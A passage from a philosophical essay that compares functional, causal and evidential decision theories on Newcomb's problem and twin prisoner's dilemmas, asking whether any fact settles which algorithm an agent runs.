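Against the twin, there can't be a proof that defecting leads to $1,001,000. If there were, the agent would find it and defect. Its twin would do the same, each would get $1,000, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Against the stranger, the proof is easy, since the stranger's program visibly cooperates whatever happens. Modal UDT therefore gives the advice that FDT's supporters want in both cases, without relying on whether the agent and its partner run the same algorithm. Demski cites this as a sign that FDT's strange suppositions make some sense. A deterministic agent does only one thing, but until it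 has decided, there may be several acts that it can't prove it won't take. Demski admits that calling modal UDT a version of FDT is a little awkward, because it doesn't use FDT's graphs.

### When proofs mislead or run out

The order of the search matters. Suppose an agent instead accepts the first claim it can prove about each act, and then compares the acts. If it first proves "if I cooperate, I get nothing" and "if I defect, I get $1,000", it defects, and so does its twin. The claim about cooperating is then true, but only in the logician's sense that an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The agent has lost $999,000 by acting on a claim that its own action made true. Such proofs are a real danger, and Löb's theorem, a standard result, explains how an agent can find one.

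Searching from the best outcome downwards avoids the problem here, because an agent that concluded without grounds that an action had a high payoff would take that action and so refute the conclusion. But the search order is part of the agent's design, so two agents in the same situation could get different advice because they try proofs in different orders. A defender can justify one order by its results, although this means judging the definition of dependence by whether it gives the verdicts FDT's supporters already favour.

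Sometimes no proof exists, and Modal UDT then falls back on a default act. But failing to prove a connection between two processes doesn't show that they are independent. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, which proposes using consistency proofs to make sense of FDT's impossible suppositions, accepts a similar limit.

An agent can also do worse because it can prove more. Suppose the predictor relies on a short program that the agent has time to run before choosing. The agent works out whether the opaque box is full, proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, and takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent, so it leaves the box empty. An agent with less computing power, or one that chose not to run the program, might have left with $1,000,000. People who work on these theories call this the problem of the agent that simulates its predictor, and Demski acknowledges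 that simple formal versions of FDT fail on it. If dependence is whatever the agent can deduce from its own output, then making the agent more capable can remove the dependence, even when the predictor and its method stay the same.

The method also depends on someone turning the problem into logic. In the debate thread, someone who once built a version of FDT for provability logic, a formal logic of what can be proved, says that it solves any decision problem that people convert into suitable formulas. A computer could run it, because a mechanical procedure can decide every question in that logic. But its maker calls this a bit tautological, because anyone who has agreed to convert the problem has already "gone most of the way". In Newcomb's problem, the formula for the prediction has to contain the formula for the agent. A programmer can see this from the code if the predictor and the agent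 are both programs, but if the agent is a person, someone has to decide which formula describes the person's brain.

An agent can make predictions from a description of its algorithm even if that description isn't the only correct one. Shagrir's voltage device is an AND gate at one threshold and an OR gate at another, and both descriptions are true of the voltages it actually produces, so someone who reasons carefully from either won't deduce anything false about the device. But an FDT agent also reasons from false suppositions, and then the two descriptions can have different implications. "Suppose the gate had output 1" means a voltage above 5 on one description and above 2.5 on the other. If the mechanism that fills the opaque box responds only above 5 volts, the first supposition implies that the money is in the box, while the second leaves that open. So the agent may still need a unique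 description to know what it is supposing.

The person who defined consequences in terms of source code doesn't know how to apply the definition to humans, who don't know their own source code, and somewhat suspects that thinking in terms of algorithms might be the wrong approach. DiGiovanni goes further and finds it more plausible that algorithms are just abstractions we use to represent physical processes.

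### A probability of dependence

Someone who can't run trials or prove anything can still assign a probability to the dependence. With the usual payoffs, that probability doesn't have to be high.

Let *q* be the probability that the prediction depends on the agent's choice. Taking one box is $979,000 better if it does and $1,000 worse if it doesn't, so the expected advantage of taking one box is *q* × $980,000 − $1,000. This is positive when *q* is above the threshold given earlier, 1 in 980, or about 0.1%.

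| Probability of dependence | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.01% | −$902 |
| 0.1% (1 in 980) | $0 |
| 1% | $8,800 |
| 50% | $489,000 |

An agent who is 99% sure that there is no dependence should still take one box. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If the transparent box holds *T*, the opaque box holds *M* when full, and the predictor is right with probability *a*, then *q*, the agent's probability that there is dependence, has to exceed *T* / ((2*a* − 1) × *M*). Bentham's Bulldog uses a version with $1,000 in the transparent box and $2,000 in the opaque box when it is full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent would need to be more than 51% confident in dependence to take one box.

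The formula is also a problem for pragmatic FDT, which uses the same weighting in its third step. Its author says that an agent facing a shrewd human predictor who goes by gut feeling should usually take both boxes. But if that person is right 60% of the time and the payoffs are the usual ones, the formula favors taking one box whenever the probability of an exploitable isomorphism is above 0.5%. The author grants that the agent's decision process and such a person's prediction are really connected, so it is hard to see how the agent could put the probability any lower than that. The procedure would then recommend taking one box.

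The calculation assumes that any dependence pairs taking one box with a full box. An agent might also give some probability, *r*, to the opposite pairing, in which choosing one box makes the predictor expect two. The advantage of taking one box is then (*q* − *r*) × $980,000 − $1,000, which depends on how much more likely the first pairing is than the second. This answers MacAskill's problem about the economy better than saying that nobody has found a match. If a person has no more reason to pair a boom with "one box" than with "two boxes", the two possibilities cancel out, however large the boom.

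### What would the probability be about?

If there is no fact about whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, it is unclear what the agent is 1% sure of.

In a forum discussion of how far similar agents' choices depend on each other, Treutlein treats the probability as uncertainty about an ordinary fact. Once two algorithms and their situations are fully specified, the algorithms are either logically identical or not. Dependence seems to come in degrees only because we are unsure about the details. This view is clear, but it assumes the kind of fact that MacAskill denies. It also sets a very strict standard. Treutlein can imagine concluding that humans never correlate with anything, in which case the probability that a person and a realistic predictor meet the standard could be far below 0.1%.

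A different candidate comes from *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, which defends FDT. If the predictor works by simulating the agent in enough detail, the agent can't tell whether it is the person in front of the boxes or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice directly causes the prediction. Suppose the simulation is accurate, the agent cares about the person's money in either case, and *s* is the probability of being the simulation. Taking one box rather than both then gains $1,000,000 with probability *s* and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is better if *s* is above 1 in 1,001. That is also about 0.1%, and here the probability seems to be about something definite. But the argument covers only predictors that create something the agent might be. A commenter on the piece points out that a predictor could analyse a brain carefully without running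 a faithful copy of it, and FDT is supposed to recommend the same choice in that case.

In the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski more radically suggests treating what would happen under a different output as subjective, rather than as an objective fact we have to discover before we can apply FDT. Many people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief already think that nothing outside an agent determines the right ones. Another commenter, writing under the defence of FDT, similarly treats subjunctive dependence as a feature of our models of the world rather than of the world itself.

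This seems coherent. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain has an opinion about the weather, and doesn't need a further fact that makes 70% the correct figure. In the same way, an agent can have different expectations supposing it takes one box than supposing it takes both, without believing in a dependence that makes those expectations correct. On this view, *q* measures how much the agent's expectations about the box differ between the two suppositions, and is no longer the probability that some connection is real.

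The drawback is that FDT no longer determines which expectations an agent should have. Whether it rains is evidence about who forecast the weather well, but nothing that happens in Newcomb's problem reveals what the prediction would have been if the agent had chosen differently. Two agents with the same evidence might set *q* at 99% and at zero, and FDT would have the first take one box and the second take both. The second agent does what CDT recommends, and a supporter of FDT who accepts Demski's suggestion has no grounds for calling that a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theories only for agents whose models are accurate, and a model can't be accurate about dependence if there is no fact about dependence. Demski concedes that more indeterminacy is worse, even for someone who already tolerates some.

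Comparing winnings is not a reliable way to set *q*, because it can support a high *q* where FDT requires a low one. Agents with a high *q* usually win $1,000,000 when the predictor simulates them. But when the predictor reads a gene, people who take one box also end up richer, because most of them have the favourable gene, and FDT still recommends taking both boxes.

Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, might constrain these expectations more strictly. It would let an agent be uncertain about its own output while trusting arithmetic, which partly answers Schwarz's complaint that such an agent has inconsistent probabilities. In the 2019 comments, though, Demski reports that the method had so far yielded only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional". This conditional describes what the agent should expect on learning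 its output, so it is closer in spirit to EDT, and it agrees with FDT on some problems but not all.

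## Do rival decision theories need the same kind of fact?

Some defenders of FDT accept that it is often unclear which algorithm a system runs. They reply that we also need facts about computation for other purposes, and that CDT and EDT rest on facts that are just as doubtful.

### Minds and observers

Demski makes the first argument about suffering, as mentioned earlier, and also about uncertainty over which observer one is.

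Suppose a laboratory scans a sleeping woman's brain and starts nine simulations of it, each meant to have the experience of waking in her room. When she wakes, she wonders whether she is the woman or a simulation. If all nine have her experiences and she gives each observer equal weight, the probability that she is the woman is 1 in 10. But if a machine has her experiences only when it runs the same computation as her brain, she needs to know how many of the nine run it. If there is no fact about how many do, there is no right number of simulations to use in calculating the probability.

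This argument, like the one about suffering, doesn't apply to someone who rejects computational theories of mind. Such a person could count the woman as the only observer.

Even if we accept such theories, the facts that matter for consciousness may not be the ones FDT needs. A theory of consciousness could hold that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same causal organisation, whatever their outputs stand for. An agent couldn't use that theory to work out whether the predictor's green lamp stands for "one box".

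Vagueness is a further difficulty for FDT. There may be no sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals, and a theory of mind can leave the borderline cases open, but a person in front of two boxes has to choose. Suppose that, on the best account, the degree to which the predictor matches the agent can be specified only as somewhere between 20% and 80%, and the agent treats this as the probability of dependence. With the usual payoffs, every figure in that range favours taking one box. If the opaque box holds only $2,000 when full, the threshold is about 51%, which falls within the range, so FDT gives no definite advice.

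A follower of CDT who cares about suffering may also need to know which computations are running, to judge how bad an outcome is. But CDT's rule for choosing doesn't refer to algorithms, so they can still apply it to a choice about boxes of money without knowing which computations are running. A follower of FDT needs such facts to work out what an act would lead to.

### Are causal facts any better?

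MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone explains what would change if an agent's output were different. Demski replies that CDT is one too, because it also takes the causal structure of a problem as given. Yudkowsky had made this point in an earlier document on timeless decision theory, a predecessor of FDT. Correlations alone usually fit several causal graphs, so anyone who applies CDT needs some other basis for choosing among them.

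A commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog adds that Pearl's definitions of causation are fairly circular. Roughly, X causes Y if intervening on X changes Y, and an intervention on X is an action that affects Y only through X. The definition of intervention therefore already relies on causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists circularity as one of two standard complaints about such theories. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that one seemingly natural way of deciding which actions count as interventions is circular.

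Suppose someone claims that barometers cause storms. A sceptic turns the needle to "storm" by hand, and the sky stays clear. The believer answers that this was not a real intervention, because turning the needle by hand also changed how the weather depends on barometers. If an action counts as an intervention only when the graph's predictions come true, no action can refute the graph.

Other versions of CDT use closest possible worlds instead of graphs. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000" is true if some world where I take both and get $1,000 is closer to ours than any world where I take both and don't get $1,000. Another commenter asks whether there is a fact about which world is closest.

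Sometimes the answer affects what CDT recommends. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses a bet that pays only if something violates the actual laws of nature. Suppose the world is deterministic and someone declines the bet. Lewis holds that the closest world where the person accepts contains a small "miracle", a breach of those laws that makes the different choice possible. So if the person had bet, they would have won. Dmitri Gallow's model treats the bet and the miracle as independent, so the person would have lost.

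The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer reviews other counterexamples to Lewis's account and thinks they suggest that closeness has to depend on what is causally independent of what. This again threatens to make the account circular, though Schaffer argues that the circularity is harmless.

Graphs also don't determine what an agent controls. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* describes a case in which random electromagnetic fluctuations in someone's muscles sometimes make them take one box. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, because they change the act independently of the person's general disposition to choose. But the person doesn't control them, so it seems wrong to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that they occurred.

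CDT therefore has some of the indeterminacy that critics find in FDT, but experiments limit causal claims much more than they limit claims about which algorithm an agent is running. The sceptic and the believer could agree beforehand to toss a coin on each of a thousand days to decide whether someone turns the needle to "storm". If storms were no more common on the days when the needle was turned, almost everybody would give up the claim that barometers cause storms. The believer could still invent an excuse, but would need a different one for every such experiment.

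Demski doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn than the structure FDT requires. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot may find it easier to infer that it directly controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. But an experiment can correct this mistake. If the robot chooses its moves for 100 rounds by flipping a coin that only it sees, the copy's moves will no longer follow the robot's, which is good evidence that the robot's moves don't cause them.

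A supporter of FDT will say that this experiment is irrelevant, because the coin replaced the algorithm the two robots share. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't identify an experiment that would be relevant. Giving both robots the same new inputs would show only whether their behaviour matches, and nobody can change the output of a mathematical function and observe the result. Demski himself says that it would be an "unprincipled accident" if ordinary methods of finding causes produced the structure FDT needs.

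CDT can also often do without the causal claims that are hardest to test. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of someone who guesses "heads" in a coin-tossing game and loses. On average, guessing "heads" rather than "tails" makes no difference to a player's winnings, as an experiment could confirm. But given that this player guessed "heads" and lost, guessing "tails" would have been worth $10,000 more. Claims about what would have happened, given what did happen, usually require stronger assumptions, which are often untestable. A player who is still deciding needs to know only the average effect of each guess.

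Causal claims depend on which variables we choose, much as claims about algorithms depend on how we group physical states. But the rules of Newcomb's problem specify the variables, which are the boxes taken and the money inside them, so causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't require anyone to interpret the states of a brain.

Demski originally made a more ambitious argument, that physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event ultimately means supposing different mathematics. If so, CDT would have to make sense of impossible suppositions too. A commenter replied that we can describe a physical system by its state and the rules for how it changes, then ask what would follow if the state suddenly became different. Such a jump would break the laws of physics, which causes other problems, but the question is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, writing that "one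 has to say more" than that physics is maths.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the related charge that CDT imagines a person's act changing while their decision function stays the same. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Schwarz's reply that someone who considers taking one box can also imagine their decision function outputting "one box". This reply seems right for most versions of CDT. It means that the worlds being compared are possible, though it doesn't show that there is always a fact about which possible world is closest.

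### What EDT gives up

EDT needs only the probability of each outcome given each act, so it doesn't need a verdict on whether two systems run the same algorithm. If the predictor's green lamp has come on for 99% of the people who took one box, an EDT agent can use that record without deciding what green stands for. A clever mapping might pair part of the US economy with the agent's brain, but the match is irrelevant to EDT unless the agent's act is evidence about the economy. Similarity between two agents can still be useful evidence about what each will do, but EDT doesn't require one correct standard of similarity.

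The drawback is that EDT by itself can't distinguish two cases that FDT's supporters want to treat differently. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, with the original payoffs, against one of two partners. One is a twin who reasons as the agent does. The other is a stranger who reasons quite differently but has the same version of a gene that strongly influences people's choices. Suppose also that, whichever choice the agent makes, either partner has a 99.9% probability of making the same one.

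| | Twin | Stranger with the same gene |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff under EDT if the agent cooperates | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Expected payoff under EDT if the agent defects | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| EDT's advice | cooperate | cooperate |
| FDT's intended advice | cooperate | defect |

FDT treats the stranger's choice like the smoking lesion, since a different output from the agent's decision function would not change anyone's genes. FDT therefore recommends taking the extra $1,000. EDT cannot make this distinction when the probabilities are the same.

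A gene might make people more likely to cooperate by giving them an urge to do so. An agent who notices the urge then already has most of the evidence about the gene, and the choice itself may add nothing. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of evidential decision theory (EDT). The defence doesn't help when the gene works in a way the agent can't detect.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is a mistake to distinguish such cases at all. The essay describes two predictors, one who checks for a gene and one who runs a simulation. Both are right 99.9% of the time, and they are wrong about the same people. Suppose both send their predictions to the boxes, and whichever signal arrives first determines how much money goes in. Since the signals always agree, it surely doesn't matter which arrives first. Yet FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes if the gene-based prediction arrives first and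 one box if the simulation-based prediction does.

A commenter replies that FDT recommends taking both boxes in both cases. If the simulation always agrees with the gene, it doesn't respond to any reasoning that could lead the person to act against their gene, so a different recommendation from FDT would not change the simulated choice. This reply works if the two predictors *would* agree however the person reasoned. If they only happen to agree about everyone they have examined, a new argument for taking one box might change the simulation's prediction but not the gene reader's. FDT can then treat the two predictors differently, but only by relying on claims about what would have happened, and EDT's main advantage here is that it doesn't need such claims.

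EDT has a separate problem with agents that are computer programs. Demski points out in a comment under MacAskill's post that such an agent may be able to prove which action it will take. If it proves that it will take one box, the probability that it takes both is zero, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that it takes both requires dividing by zero. This problem is serious, but it would arise even if everyone agreed about which algorithm the agent was running.

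### Supposing a different kind of agent

A decision theory could match more of FDT's results than CDT does by changing what the agent supposes. Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This describes a disposition, so it doesn't require us to identify one function that the agent's brain computes.

If we work out the consequences causally, this supposition often gives the advice FDT's supporters want. Suppose the predictor simulated the agent. If the agent had been a one-boxer, the simulation would have taken one box, and the predictor would have filled the opaque box. A predictor who reads a gene would have seen the same gene, because changing the agent's disposition doesn't change the gene that produced it. So the agent takes one box in the first case and both in the second. The supposition also avoids the problem in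 Schwarz's case of the miserable father, since a son's disposition has no effect on whether his father had children.

It loses most of the cases with no causal connection. If two twins reason alike because of a shared upbringing, a different disposition in one would not change the other's, so each defects. If a machine copied the agent yesterday, the original's disposition influenced the copy's, but not the other way round. The original should therefore cooperate and the copy should defect, which is odd because the two may have exactly the same thoughts. An agent who gives equal probability to being either one would cooperate, since a 50% chance of influencing a partner's choice is more than enough with these payoffs.

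Schwarz does not recommend acting on the supposition, and thinks it would be insane to refuse a blackmailer who wants a single payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret. He would rather build a CDT agent with different desires. In his version of the twin dilemma, two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A clone who cares as much about the other's sentence as her own never does worse by staying silent. If the other stays silent too, they serve a total of two years instead of ten, and if the other confesses, the total is ten either way. This approach requires no facts about algorithms, but it gets the clones to cooperate by changing what they want. Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

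### Judging dispositions as well as acts

MacAskill's substitute is a global version of CDT, which evaluates dispositions, rules and characters as well as acts. The right one of each kind is whichever has the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This can happen if, for example, the person will play many times, or if others can tell what sort of person they are dealing with. MacAskill denies that this makes one thing both rational and irrational, because cooperating is an irrational act that comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

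The theory needs only causal facts, but it gives the same verdict as CDT on the question FDT was designed to answer: someone already facing Newcomb's boxes should take both. It may have been better to become a one-boxer before the predictor's examination, but that advice comes too late for someone who had never heard of the problem. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, similarly treats theories like FDT as accounts of which commitments to make. This approach is limited because FDT is supposed to give the same advice to an agent who had no opportunity to commit as to everyone else.

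The substitutes differ from FDT and EDT as follows:

| | Predictor simulates the agent | Predictor reads a gene | Twin with a shared upbringing, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT, as intended | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| EDT, with strong correlations | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Schwarz's supposition, read causally | one box | both boxes | defect |
| Global CDT: best act | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
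| Global CDT: best disposition | one-boxer | two-boxer | defector |

The best disposition also depends on what the world is like. MacAskill would hope his daughter followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if he knew she didn't have it. He expects the best procedure for a real agent to be a messy collection of rules of thumb.

Demski objects that separating acts from dispositions doesn't remove the conflict between them. Under CDT, an agent should often adopt something like FDT before facing these problems, and Demski thinks the best procedure should lead to the best acts. MacAskill can reply that a generally good disposition, such as a habit of keeping promises, may sometimes produce a bad act.

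Demski also points out that if a global theory can evaluate anything, it can evaluate "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". If the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, the best output in Newcomb's problem is "one box", as FDT says. To keep the global theory from giving this verdict, MacAskill has to deny that such an output is a definite thing to evaluate, which brings back the dispute over whether any fact settles which algorithm the agent and predictor are running.
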